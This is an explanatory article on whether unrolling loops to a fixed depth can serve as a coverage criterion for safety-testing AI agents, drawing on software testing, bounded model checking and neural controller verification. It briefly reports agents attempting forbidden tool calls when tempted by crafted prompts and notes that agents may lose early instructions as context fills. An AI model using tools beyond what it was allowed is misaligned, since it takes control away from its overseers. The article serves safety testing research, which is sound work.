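# Loop unrolling to a fixed depth as a coverage criterion for testing the safety of AI agents

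## What are loop unrolling and an AI agent's control loop?

Loop unrolling rewrites a loop in a computer program as a finite series of copies of the instructions it repeats. Compilers unroll loops to make programs run faster. Unrolling is also useful in testing, because a loop may repeat any number of times and nobody can try every case. Unrolling to a fixed depth n gives testers a manageable subset, the executions that go round the loop at most n times.

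An AI agent also runs in a loop. A language model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. The model may choose an unsafe action on the first pass or on the fortieth. What would it mean to cover an agent's possible sequences of actions up to depth n, and how much could a tester learn from that about whether the agent is safe?

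### A loop and its unrolling

Here is a loop that adds up the prices in a shopping basket:

```
while the basket is not empty:
    take one item out
    add its price to the total
```

The first line holds the condition for going on, and the other two lines are the loop's body. How often the body runs depends on the basket. As Huang, Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Loop unrolling*, point out, nobody can read the number of repetitions off the program text, and this is one of the main difficulties in testing programs automatically. Unrolling to depth 2 replaces the loop with nested conditionals:

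```
if the basket is not empty:
    take one item out
    add its price to the total
    if the basket is not empty:
        take one item out
        add its price to the total
        if the basket is not empty:
            give up
```

For baskets of zero, one or two items, this program gives the same total as the loop. With three items it reaches "give up" because the basket is beyond depth 2, not because the sum is wrong. Unrolling to depth 3 handles baskets of three as well as the smaller ones. Huang and colleagues, who also give a formal definition, warn against assuming that every number of repetitions can occur. A loop over the months of the year always runs twelve times, so unrolling it to depth 2 captures no complete execution.

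### Branch coverage and the paths it leaves out

A coverage criterion is a rule that says what a set of tests must exercise to count as sufficient. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes using one either as a stopping rule, which the tests meet or don't, or as a measurement of how much they exercise, such as 80% of the program's branches. Neither use depends on whether the program produced the right answers, so those need a separate check.

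Branch coverage is the criterion that industry uses most. It requires the tests to take every branch, meaning every transfer of control from one point in the program to another, at least once. The basket loop has two branches at its condition, one into the body and one out of the loop. A single test with one item in the basket takes both, giving 100% coverage. Huang and colleagues write that, in practice, branch coverage treats a loop like a conditional whose body runs once or not at all.

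Suppose the programmer had written "set the total to its price" instead of "add its price to the total". The total would still be correct for an empty basket or a basket of one item. The mistake appears only with two or more items, and branch coverage doesn't require a test with more than one.

A fault can also appear only at one particular number of loop iterations. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) gives the example of a function that searches a list and moves the item it finds to the front. The programmer forgot to initialize one variable, but the function fails only when the item is second in the list, because for later items an earlier pass through the loop has already set the variable. Tests with an empty list and with the item first, third or missing cover every branch without exposing the fault.

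At the other extreme, path coverage requires testing every route through the program from start to finish. The basket loop has one path for no items, one for a single item, one for two, and so on without limit. Path coverage is measured as the number of paths tested divided by the total number of paths. *Structural Testing* points out that when the total is infinite, coverage is zero however many tests are run.

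The loop count-K criterion is a long-standing compromise, which Zhu and colleagues trace back to the mid-1970s. It requires tests that run each loop zero times, once, twice and so on up to K times. For the basket and K = 2, three tests are enough, and they also cover every path up to that depth because the loop body has no branches. If the body contains a single choice, such as a discount for items on offer, each pass can go two ways. There is then one path with no passes, two with one pass and four with two, which makes seven up to depth 2 and 2,047 up to depth 10. "Covered to depth 10" could therefore mean eleven tests or 2,047, depending on whether the tester counts repetitions or paths.

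### The agent's loop

*VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building verification into agents, defines an agent as a language model that receives a goal and calls tools in a control loop until it decides it has finished. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a web search or a command on the user's computer. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program called the harness runs the tool calls, keeps the history and repeats the loop. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2026) also lists memory management and guardrails among the harness's jobs. The loop is short, but the whole harness can be large, and that of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has over 196,000 lines of code.

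```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    reply = call the model with history
    add reply to history
    if reply requests no tools:
        stop and return reply
    run the requested tools
    add their results to history
```

One pass through this loop is a step: one model call and the actions it requests. The vendors' own vocabulary is less settled. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, calls each pass a "turn", and so does Anthropic in the documentation for its agent software. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's coding agent and uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which may take in hundreds of tool calls. (The "unrolling" in that title means explaining, and has nothing to do with testing.)

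Anthropic gives a small example, in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts.

1. The model requests a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and adds the output, three failures, to the history.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests. The harness adds both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests. All three now pass.
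4. The model replies with text alone, reporting the fix. The reply requests no tools, so the loop ends.

Unrolled, this run is four nested model calls. After each call, the harness checks whether the reply requests tools; the first three replies do and the fourth does not. The run has four steps but five tool calls, because steps 2 and 3 contain two each, so depth in steps differs from depth in actions. A tester who recorded only the number of steps would also miss what the actions were. In GitHub's four-step example, a user asks how something works in a codebase, and the agent searches, reads some files, reads some more and answers. That run changes nothing on disk, whereas the run on auth.ts rewrites a file.

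### Matching the parts

| Program loop | Agent's loop | In the auth.ts run |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Task | The request to fix the tests |
| Loop body | Step | For example, edit the file and run the tests again |
| Program state | History plus environment | Replies and tool results so far, and the files on the disk |
| Exit condition | The model's decision to stop | The text-only reply in step 4 |

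Unlike the basket loop, which can run its body zero times, an agent's loop calls the model before it checks whether to stop, so even the shortest run has one step.

For safety testing, the entry for program state has to cover more than the agent's context window, the text that the model can take in at one call. In an ordinary program, the state consists of the values of all the variables and the point that execution has reached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which draws up a similar list of correspondences in the terms of reinforcement learning, limits the state to the contents of the context window and puts files and tools under a separate heading, the environment. But tool calls change the machine they run on, and Bolin notes that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it has edited rather than its closing message. A file that the agent deletes in step 3 is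 still missing in step 30, even if the history no longer mentions the deletion. The deletion may drop out of the history because both the Anthropic and the OpenAI harness replace older messages with a shorter version when the context window fills up. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive this.

An agent's control loop differs from the basket loop in two ways. First, the same basket gives the same total every time, but the harness samples the model's output at random. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) starts from the observation that the same prompt, tools and model can produce different behaviour from one run to the next. Second, a tester can read the basket loop's exit condition in the code, but an agent's exit can depend on the model's output. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent whose code specifies only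 that the loop continues while the model's replies request tools. Unless the developers have added a cap on steps, time or money, nothing in that code determines when the run will end.

### Which coverage criteria exist for agents

Branch coverage works on a harness because a harness is ordinary code. Xiong and colleagues measured it for ten widely used open-source agents, using the developers' own tests. On average, the tests covered 37% of the branches in the whole codebase and 41% of those in code that depends on the model's output. Coverage of this model-dependent code ranged from 7% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 83% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. The team also sampled 700 decision points that depend on model output and found that the tests never reached half of them. Coverage was worst for decisions about orchestration, the flow of control in the agent. The tests exercised every outcome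 for 14% of these decisions, compared with 38% of decisions about handling tool calls. The team suggests this may be because orchestration depends on what has accumulated over earlier interactions, all of which a test must first reproduce.

Better tests of this kind would still not show how the agent behaves. The developers' tests mostly replace the model with prepared replies, so they test the harness and not the model's choices. Branch coverage is also as weak a requirement for an agent's loop as it is for the basket loop, because the run on auth.ts alone takes every branch in the pseudocode above.

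Other criteria are based on what the agent does. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) study systems of agents that pass work to one another. They draw a graph of the agents, the tools each may and may not use, and the permitted handovers, then require tests that exercise every item in the graph. In one example, an airline's triage agent hands a passenger to a seat-booking agent, which can hand the passenger back. The two agents could repeat these handovers indefinitely, but one in each direction satisfies the criterion, so, like branch coverage, it does not require tests of repetition. Across ten workflows, prompts written to tempt an agent into using a forbidden tool led to an attempted call for 23 of the 248 forbidden pairings of agent and tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that full coverage of the graph does not guarantee safety.

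Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* comes closest to a depth criterion. It defines decision-path coverage as the number of different paths testers have observed, divided by an estimate of how many are possible, since the true number may be infinite for open-ended agents. The paper gives two ways to make this estimate. One extrapolates from the number of paths observed only once or twice. The other applies when the developer has written an explicit graph of the agent's possible transitions, and it counts the paths through that graph up to a maximum depth. As in loop testing, the bound makes the number of paths finite. But this method counts only paths through a graph the developer wrote, and an agent built on the plain loop above has no such graph beyond the loop itself.

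*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists, and that practitioners rely on edge cases, samples of runs and failure thresholds that each project sets for itself. Where the recent literature agrees, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), it has moved from covering all possible actions towards evidence that tests have exercised the declared workflow, access rules and restrictions under realistic conditions. Unrolling depth is not an established criterion for agents, and no published evaluation of a language-model agent appears to use it. The direct evidence on the effect of extra depth comes from ordinary programs.

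## How many more faults does deeper unrolling find in ordinary programs?

In an experiment on 12 small programs, Huang and colleagues found about a quarter more faults when their tests ran a loop up to twice instead of only once. Raising the limit from five passes to eight added about 3%. Studies of larger programs also found most faults at small depths, but a few needed far more passes and could not be predicted from the shallow results.

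### Limits on passes and limits on path length

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loop count-K criterion, which limits the number of passes through each loop, to Howden (1975). In 1983 Gourlay proposed length-n path coverage, which limits the length of the path instead. It requires the tests to follow every subpath of length n or less, where a subpath is any unbroken stretch of a route through the program. A test with a basket of ten items counts only as the ten-pass case under loop count-K, but under length-n path coverage it exercises many short subpaths, such as two passes in a row.

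Either criterion can require a path that no input can produce, which testers call infeasible. No test can make the loop over the months of the year run just once or twice, so no set of tests can satisfy loop count-K for K = 2. The usual remedy is to require only the feasible paths, but Zhu and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether any input reaches a given statement. A tester who has failed to find an input that produces seven passes may be unable to tell whether none exists or the search was too short. Full path coverage remains impossible even without the infeasible paths, because the basket loop has infinitely many feasible ones.

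### Why a deeper exhaustive test cannot miss what a shallower one finds

Huang and colleagues define a loop as a set of complete executions. Let B be the loop's body and e its exit condition. An execution belongs to the loop if e is false before each pass through B and true after the last. In the paper's notation, the whole loop L and its unrolling L_i are:

```
L   = union of (¬e / B)^j \ e    for j = 0, 1, 2, ...
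L_i = union of (¬e / B)^j \ e    for j < i
```

¬e / B keeps the executions of B that start with e false, the exponent j chains j of them together, and \ e keeps the chains that end with e true. The loop is the union of all its finite unrollings. The formula for L_i allows fewer than i passes, so L_1 contains only executions that skip the body. In the paper's prose and experiments, however, level 1 means that the body runs at most once. Depth n here always means at most n passes, which is L_{n+1} in the formula.

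Raising the depth from n to n + 1 adds the executions with exactly n + 1 passes through the loop and removes none. Testing every execution up to depth 5 therefore finds every fault that testing every execution up to depth 3 would find. Huang and colleagues checked their theorems with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The guarantee holds only for exhaustive tests. In practice, a tester tries one or a few of the countless possible two-item baskets. If a fault shows up only when two items have the same price, a depth-2 suite may include such a basket while a depth-5 suite does not. If a program makes random choices, as an agent does, even repeating the same test can miss a fault that it exposed before.

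The definition also leaves out unfinished executions. Kersten, Person and colleagues, in *Improving Coverage of Test Cases Generated by Symbolic PathFinder*, give the example of a loop that counts a number down to zero and does something special when the number is 10. If the number starts at 10, the special case occurs on the first pass, but the loop exits only after the tenth, so an unrolling to depth 9 contains no execution that reaches the special case. For the same reason, a fault on the third pass of a twenty-pass execution counts as within depth 3 only if some other input triggers it and lets the loop finish within three passes.

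### The experiment on 12 small programs

To generate a test for an exact number of passes, Huang and colleagues used a program prover, a tool that tries to show that a claim about a program holds for every input. They unrolled the loop and added a deliberately false claim after each pass, namely that the exit condition does not yet hold. For two passes through the basket loop, the idea looks like this:

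```
if the basket is not empty:
    take one item out
    add its price to the total
    if the basket is not empty:
        take one item out
        add its price to the total
        claim: the basket is still not empty
```

The prover returns a counterexample to the claim, a basket with exactly two items. With that basket as input, the original loop exits after its second pass. If no input makes the loop exit after i passes, no counterexample exists and the generator produces no test for that depth. For example, a loop over an array of fewer than ten elements gets no test with ten passes.

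A loop body without branches gets one test for each depth. If the body has m branches, the generator requires a separate test of each branch in the final pass, so depth n needs up to m × n tests. The basket loop with a discount for some items has two branches, so it would need 20 tests for depth 10. These would leave nearly all of its 2,046 paths with one to ten passes untested.

Each of the 12 programs had one loop and between 32 and 128 lines of code. They included binary search, factorial and the greatest common divisor. The team injected random errors into correct versions and tried depths from 1 to 15. They generated each suite 20 times because the prover's solver picks different inputs with different random seeds. The tests exposed 251 distinct faults. The last column of the table shows the paper's totals minus those for binary search.

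| Depth | Found by 20 repetitions together | Average per repetition | Found together, without binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 (69.3%) | 159.75 (63.7%) | 140 |
| 2 | 219 (87.3%) | 188.25 (75.0%) | 168 |
| 5 | 242 (96.4%) | 202.85 (80.8%) | 173 |
| 8 | 250 (99.6%) | 208 (82.9%) | 176 |

Deeper suites also contain more tests, but that alone doesn't explain why depth-2 suites find more faults than depth-1 suites. Twenty depth-1 suites together found 174 faults, fewer than the 188 that a single depth-2 suite found on average. Beyond depth 2, however, trying different inputs could make up for a lack of depth. Twenty depth-2 suites together found 219 faults, more than the average depth-8 suite, although they also contained several times as many tests as it did.

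More than half of the gain came from binary search, where deeper unrolling raised the number of faults found from 34 to 74. In the other 11 programs, tests at depth 2 found 168 of the 177 faults found at any depth. Linear search and an addition routine gained nothing from extra depth. Their loops do little on each pass, and Huang and colleagues suggest that loops with complicated conditions or dependencies between variables benefit more from deeper unrolling.

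Several depths in a row without a new fault are weak evidence that none remain. The tests of the factorial program found 17 faults at every depth from 2 to 10, then an eighteenth at depth 11. For a program that checks whether a number is prime, they found 22 faults at depths 1 to 7 and one more at depth 8. The experiment stopped at depth 8 for that program and the greatest common divisor program because generating or running the tests became intractable. It stopped at depth 10 for binary search and square root. Each extra pass of binary search needs an array about twice as long, because each pass halves the part left to search.

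The percentages are also shares of the 251 faults that at least one suite found, so a fault that appears only on the thirtieth pass would be missing from both the total and the count of faults found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs are small and many of the faults are artificial. They found no "magic unrolling number", and although a depth of about five looked sensible to them, they want many more experiments on large, representative programs before anyone makes it a guideline.

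### Loops in larger programs

For any unrolling depth chosen in advance, a programmer can easily write a loop whose behavior changes only beyond that depth. Another example from Kersten and colleagues is a program that does something different only if its loop has run exactly 20 times, and the number could as easily have been 2,000. The example doesn't show how common such loops are in real software.

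Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Characteristic Studies of Loop Problems for Structural Test Generation via Symbolic Execution*, examined 2,686 loops in 16 open-source applications. The number of passes depended on the input in 82% of them. They then ran Microsoft's test generator Pex on loops whose results affect a later branch, once with its usual search strategy and once with a limit of two passes. Pex could explore 266 of these loops, and it reached the later branches for 186 without the limit and 172 with it. The study compared coverage, so we can't tell from these results how many faults the limit would hide.

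Two of the applications show why the difference was so small. In Wix, a function reads a version number one character at a time and takes a separate branch if it contains more than three dots. Reaching that branch takes at least four passes, which the limit did not allow. In DotNetZip, a loop reads the command-line options and has four possible paths on each pass. Pex covered all the later branches only with the limit, because without it Pex used up its resources on combinations of options. The theorem that more depth never hurts assumes that the tester can run everything, but with fixed resources a deeper search can find less.

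In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) put 89 publicly reported memory-safety defects back into four operating systems for embedded devices. They then looked for the defects with bounded model checking, an automated search of every execution up to set limits. They started with a limit of 1 for each loop and raised it only where some line of code would not otherwise run. This exposed 66 of the defects (74%). Higher loop limits exposed four more, and allowing longer strings exposed another.

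Four of those five defects involved copying a string into a buffer of fixed size. One or two passes execute every line of a copying loop, so Amusuo and colleagues had no reason to unroll further for line coverage. The overflow happens only when the string is longer than the buffer, so the buffer's size determines how far a test must unroll the loop. One of the defects required strings of up to 32 characters, and the team's default was 20.

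The team had to set individual limits for 92 loops. Of these, 58 needed a limit of only 2 or 3, but loops that handle strings needed up to 65. (The tool, CBMC, counts jumps back to the start of the loop, according to Diffblue's *CProver manual*, so its limits may not exactly match depth as defined here.) Depth was not the main obstacle to finding defects. The team found three defects only after including code from other files, and missed ten because the tool ran out of memory.

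### The small scope hypothesis

According to the small scope hypothesis, testing a program on all inputs within some small scope finds a high proportion of its errors. If this is true, exhaustive testing of small cases is very useful. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) credits the hypothesis to Jackson and Damon (1996). Scope limits the size of the input, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and not the number of passes through a loop. The two grow together when a loop visits each item once, but in binary search ten passes are enough for an array of hundreds of elements.

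In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ten data structures, including search trees, heaps and linked lists. They made between 205 and 297 faulty versions of each by changing small details of the code, then ran every valid input up to a given size. Adding and removing elements in a search tree with up to seven nodes required 41,300 inputs, which took less than ten seconds to generate. With maximum sizes of five to seven, the tests caught more than 90% of the faulty versions for eight of the structures and about 89% and 90% for the other two. Some of the versions they missed weren't actually faulty, because the change didn't affect what the program did.

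One of the faults was in a loop that removes an element from a search tree. The loop should move one node further down on each pass, but the altered version always starts again from the same node. Both versions behave identically with zero passes or one. When the correct version would make two passes, the altered one never stops. Trees with up to four nodes cover all the removal code without needing a second pass, so the fault first shows up in a tree with five.

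Marinov and colleagues also asked whether testing every small input was better than sampling. They compared all inputs up to a given size with an equal number chosen at random from inputs up to one size larger. The random tests did worse on five data structures, by at most one percentage point, equally well on three, and better on two, by about two and five points. All these inputs were small, so the experiment supports the claim that small inputs expose most faults much more than it supports the claim that testers have to run every one of them.

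Oetsch and colleagues repeated the exercise with answer-set programs, which state the rules of a problem and leave a solver to find the solutions. They measured scope by the number of distinct constants, such as the names of objects, in the input. Catch rates often jumped at a particular scope. For a solitaire puzzle, the rate rose from 4% at scope 4 to 96% at scope 6. For a knight's tour of a chessboard, an exhaustive check at scope 5 covered more than 10²² inputs but caught practically none of the 292 faulty versions, so passing it was almost no evidence that a program was correct. Testing at scope 6 caught 77% of them.

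Some programs have no meaningful small cases. A tic-tac-toe program in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) has no valid input until the tests allow arrays of nine elements, one for each square. The paper reports the best results at a medium scope for 23 of 31 benchmark programs. For the kind of program they study, Oetsch and colleagues suggest estimating a starting scope by adding the number of constants in the program to the largest number of variables in any one rule. They also prove that, even for a restricted class of programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether passing every test up to a given scope means that the program is correct.

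### What would have to hold for other systems

The hypothesis is a generalization from the programs people have tried. It holds in another kind of system only if most faults that show up in long executions also show up in some short one. This is not true of the string buffers, but it is plausible for a search tree, because a tree of a thousand nodes consists of the same small arrangements of parents and children as a tree of six.

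Testers would also need a way to recognize a wrong result. Marinov, Oetsch and their colleagues could compare the faulty program with the original, but testers of new software have no such original. And the faults used to establish a safe depth would have to resemble those the system produces. A wrong variable name in a loop is a reasonable model of a programmer's mistake, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model that chooses an unsafe action.

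Researchers can test an assumption of this kind separately for each type of system. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether bugs in tensor programs, which calculate with large arrays of numbers, affect so much of the output that checking a few positions will usually reveal them. Of 226 bugs, all but 13 were present at every position sampled. The least widespread bug affected only one position in a thousand.

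One reason to doubt that short runs can stand in for long ones when testing agents is that an agent may lose an early instruction once its context window fills up, which doesn't happen in a short run. An unsafe action caused by that loss would resemble the buffer overflow, because a capacity limit would set the depth at which it could first occur. Testers could make it occur in shorter runs by shrinking the context window, but they would then be testing a different agent from the one in use.

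## How have neural network controllers been checked by unrolling?

Around 2020, several groups unrolled loops containing small neural network controllers that balance a pendulum or set the speed of an internet connection. They used bounded model checking, the exhaustive search up to a set limit that Amusuo and colleagues ran on code from embedded operating systems. For some systems, bounded model checking can extend a result about the first k steps to any number of steps.

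### The formula

Bounded model checking needs three things in logical form. I describes the states in which the system can start. T, the transition relation, is true of two states if the system can move from one to the other in a single step. The property p is true of every acceptable state. For a depth of k, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, give a formula that amounts to this:

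```
I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and T(s1, s2) and ... and T(s(k-1), sk)
      and (not p(s0) or not p(s1) or ... or not p(sk))
```

The k copies of T are the unrolled loop. A solver then looks for states s0 to sk that make the whole formula true. Any such states form a run that starts in a permitted state, follows the system's rules and breaks the property within k steps. If the solver proves that no such states exist, no run of the model breaks the property within k steps.

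*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Each state has two digits, one per process, and a 1 means the process is using the resource. The system starts in 00 and can move to 01 or 10 and back. The paper then adds a faulty transition from 10 to 11. When the system is unrolled for two steps (k = 2), the solver finds the run 00, 10, 11. For k = 1 it would find nothing, because only 01 and 10 are one step away from the start.

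At k = 1, the correct and faulty systems give the same result because the formula has only one copy of T and no variable for the state after the second step.

*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to a verification tool, describes three possible verdicts. The tool reports FALSE if it finds a violation and TRUE if it has unrolled every loop completely without finding one. Otherwise it reports UNKNOWN, however deep the search went. In one example, a loop moves units one at a time from one variable to another, and the tool checks whether their sum stays the same. The sum does stay the same, but the search runs out of time and ends in UNKNOWN, because a complete unrolling would take about two billion (2³¹) passes.

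### Getting past the bound

A tool can check whether it has unrolled a loop far enough by adding a claim that the loop would now stop. This claim is an unwinding assertion. For the basket loop at depth 2 it looks like this:

```
if the basket is not empty:
    take one item out
    add its price to the total
    if the basket is not empty:
        take one item out
        add its price to the total
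claim: the basket is empty
```

Huang and colleagues inserted the opposite claim, that the basket was still not empty, to get a counterexample they could use as a test. For the claim that the basket is empty, a counterexample is a basket with three or more items, which means that depth 2 was too small. If the shop allowed at most two items, the solver would prove this claim, and a check that found no errors would then hold for the whole program. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) relies on this for loops of fixed length, such as those over 256 coefficients in an implementation of the cryptographic standard ML-KEM.

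In *CBMC*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) demonstrate the check on a binary search of a 16-element array. The tool can't determine by itself how many times the loop runs. The unwinding assertion holds with a limit of 6 and fails with any lower limit. Another of their programs repeatedly takes and releases a lock, with no useful limit on the number of passes. CBMC finds a bug in it with a limit of two but not with a limit of one. They describe the tool as suitable only for bug hunting in such programs. An agent's loop would pass the check only if the harness enforced a cap on steps.

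A system that runs forever needs a different argument. If it has few states, it soon starts to revisit old ones, and a deeper search can't find anything new. If a search to a depth called the completeness threshold finds no violations, there are none at any depth. For a property that every state must satisfy, Biere and colleagues define this threshold as the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state. The correct two-process system reaches 01 and 10 in one step and never reaches anything else, so its threshold is 1, and finding no violations at k = 1 proves it safe. The faulty system reaches 11 only at the second step, so its threshold is 2.

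To find the threshold, a tester can check whether every state reachable in i + 1 steps is also reachable in fewer, but this is difficult for realistic systems. The length of the longest path that never repeats a state is easier to calculate, but it may be far greater than the threshold. Clarke and colleagues point out that the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, a 32-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at each step has 32 variables but takes more than four billion steps to reach its last value.

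A third method, k-induction, can prove a property for every depth from two short checks. The base case is that the first k states of every run are good. The inductive step is that k good states in a row never lead to a bad one, wherever the sequence starts. Suppose a counter can store the values 0 to 7. It starts at 0 and adds one at each step, except that 2 and 7 are both followed by 0, so it only takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The property to prove is that it never reaches 4.

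- With k = 1, the base case holds because the counter starts at 0. The inductive step fails, because 3 is a good value and leads to 4. The counter never reaches 3, but the step has to consider every value that it could store.
- With k = 2, the base case holds because the first two values are 0 and 1. The inductive step now needs two good values followed by 4. The second would have to be 3, and no value leads to 3, because 2 goes to 0. No such sequence exists, so the step holds.

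Suppose the counter did reach 4. The base case shows that its first two values aren't 4, so the first 4 would come right after two good values. The inductive step rules that out.

According to *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019), whenever a proof by k-induction exists, so does a proof by an ordinary inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every single step preserves. For the counter, "the value is at most 2" is such an invariant. Finding one can be hard, and k-induction doesn't always remove the need for it. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) reports that the inductive step often fails for every k when the system is a program. This would happen to the counter if it could stay at 3 for any number of steps before moving to 4, because a 4 could then follow a run of 3s longer than any chosen k. A tester would then have to supply an invariant that excludes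 3.

When k-induction works, it can save a lot of effort. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* reports that k-induction, using automatically generated invariants, easily proves the property that would otherwise need two billion passes.

### Copying the network

At each step, a neural network controller reads the current state and chooses an action, then the environment responds. To unroll this loop to depth k, researchers make k copies of the network and connect each copy to the next through a model of the environment. A solver built for neural networks then searches for a violation of the property being checked.

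*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes two versions of whiRL, a tool that works this way. One case study is Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora's network takes 30 numbers as input, which are three statistics about delays and congestion for each of the last ten rate changes. It has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and a single output, which is positive to raise the rate, negative to lower it and zero to leave it unchanged. The environment model is largely a sliding window, in which each new input drops the oldest set of statistics and adds a new one.

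The first version, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking. Amir and colleagues illustrate this method with a simplified diagram of Aurora in which the bad state is reachable only after three steps, so a search to depth 2 would miss it. In the formal model, every state is a possible starting state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. A single copy of the network is then enough to find a bad decision, and whiRL 1.0 found that Aurora could lower its rate even after a history of excellent network conditions.

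Properties about what the controller eventually does require more copies. whiRL 1.0 could prove important properties only under very strong assumptions, for example that every run ends within a few steps. whiRL 2.0 alternates between searching for a violation and attempting a proof by k-induction, and raises k by one if neither succeeds. In a few seconds, it proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate if excellent conditions persist, because the controller can't go two states in a row without doing so. The corresponding proof for lowering the rate in poor conditions required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a desktop computer.

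These results should be read with some caution, because a solver can correctly solve a formula that misrepresents the system. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024), which presents a later tool for checking controllers, also warns against trusting verification results too much, because unknown issues could make them wrong.

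A controller for an inverted pendulum gives a better example of a violation that only a deep search can find. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, studied a network that controls a motor based on the pendulum's angle and speed. The pendulum must never dip below the horizontal. Their method divides the network's possible inputs into regions and represents the network as a linear function within each one. It can then calculate the exact set of states the system could be in after each step and use that set as the starting point for the next. They compared this with ReluPlex, a general solver for neural networks that has to start again for each new depth. The table shows how many steps each method covered in an hour.

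| Controller | Sotoudeh and Thakur's method | ReluPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, where it found a violation | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The search took about 30 minutes to find the pendulum violation. At depth 50, it had covered all of the infinitely many permitted combinations of starting angle and speed without finding a violation. This coverage is much stronger than any test suite could provide, but it did not reveal the violation one step later.

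Sotoudeh and Thakur also describe a condition under which their method could have proved safety at every depth. If every state reachable in one step from the starting states is itself a starting state, then the set of starting states is an invariant. If that set also contains no bad state, the system can never reach one.

### Networks with memory

Aurora receives its recent history as part of each input, whereas a recurrent network has a memory, a set of numbers that it carries over from one input to the next. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) write in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that unrolling was the only general method they knew of for checking such networks. Unrolling turns a network that processes k inputs into k linked copies without memory. In real applications k can be in the hundreds, and the worst-case time to check a network grows exponentially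 with its size.

Jacoby and colleagues replace the copies of the network with an invariant. In their small example, each input is between −3 and 3, and the network adds it to a running total that can't go below zero. Unrolling would need five copies of the network to check whether the total can reach 16 within five steps. They instead use the invariant that the total before step t is at most 3(t − 1). Before step 5 this is 12, and the last input can raise the total to at most 15, so it can't reach 16.

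The check needs only one copy of the network, with an ordinary input that replaces the memory and can take any value the invariant allows. The invariant needs a separate proof by induction, which is simple here because the memory starts at zero and each step adds at most 3. In tests on speaker-recognition networks, the method was orders of magnitude faster than the existing alternative.

However, the solver may report a violation that can't happen, because the invariant can allow memory values that the real network could never hold. The tool then has to look for a tighter invariant. The result can still depend on depth. In the small example, the proof covers five steps, but six inputs of 3 bring the total to 18, so the network breaks the limit at step 6.

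### The methods available in 2026

Scale remains a problem, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. Such a tool can prove that a robot won't drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, but not that it will never collide with anything. A controller can pass this check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up.

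Only a few of the tools in the survey's comparison deal with more than one step. The survey lists their approaches as control theory, monitoring during operation and temporal logic, not unrolling. The control-theory tools look for a mathematical function that defines a safe region the system can't leave, so they too depend on a kind of invariant. Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle to checking several steps and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for such checks. Most methods also assume that the tester knows how the environment behaves or can approximate it accurately.

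Verifying transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is still an open problem. Many verification methods rely on the network being piecewise linear, and a transformer's attention mechanism isn't. Transformers also read histories of varying length, which are hard to represent with existing methods.

### Would the same conditions hold for a language-model agent?

The successful checks of controllers depended on a small network with fixed weights, an explicit model of the environment, and a property written as a formula. Language-model agents differ in all three respects, to different degrees.

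The most obvious difference is size, since Aurora has 48 hidden neurons and large language models have billions of weights. Amir and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the available tools could not verify industrial networks with millions of parameters. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, an outside tester can't encode the network as a formula.

An agent's step also takes many more network evaluations than a controller's. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one evaluation. A step with a 500-token reply therefore takes 500 evaluations. Unrolling the agent by even one step would mean unrolling the network to depth 500, ten times as deep as the pendulum search.

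The pendulum's environment consists of two numbers and a few linear equations. For the agent that repaired auth.ts, the model of the environment would have to give the result of any command the agent might run. If the agent can browse the web or send email, the model would also have to cover other people and their computers. An agent limited to a booking database and ten permitted operations would be much easier to model, so this condition depends on the tools as well as the language model.

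Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool and several related ones, including whiRL, can't directly handle randomness when a property spans several steps. They suggest over-approximation, which means allowing for every outcome that could occur, however unlikely. For a language model, that could include almost any text, and the result would no longer distinguish a likely action from one that might occur once in a billion runs.

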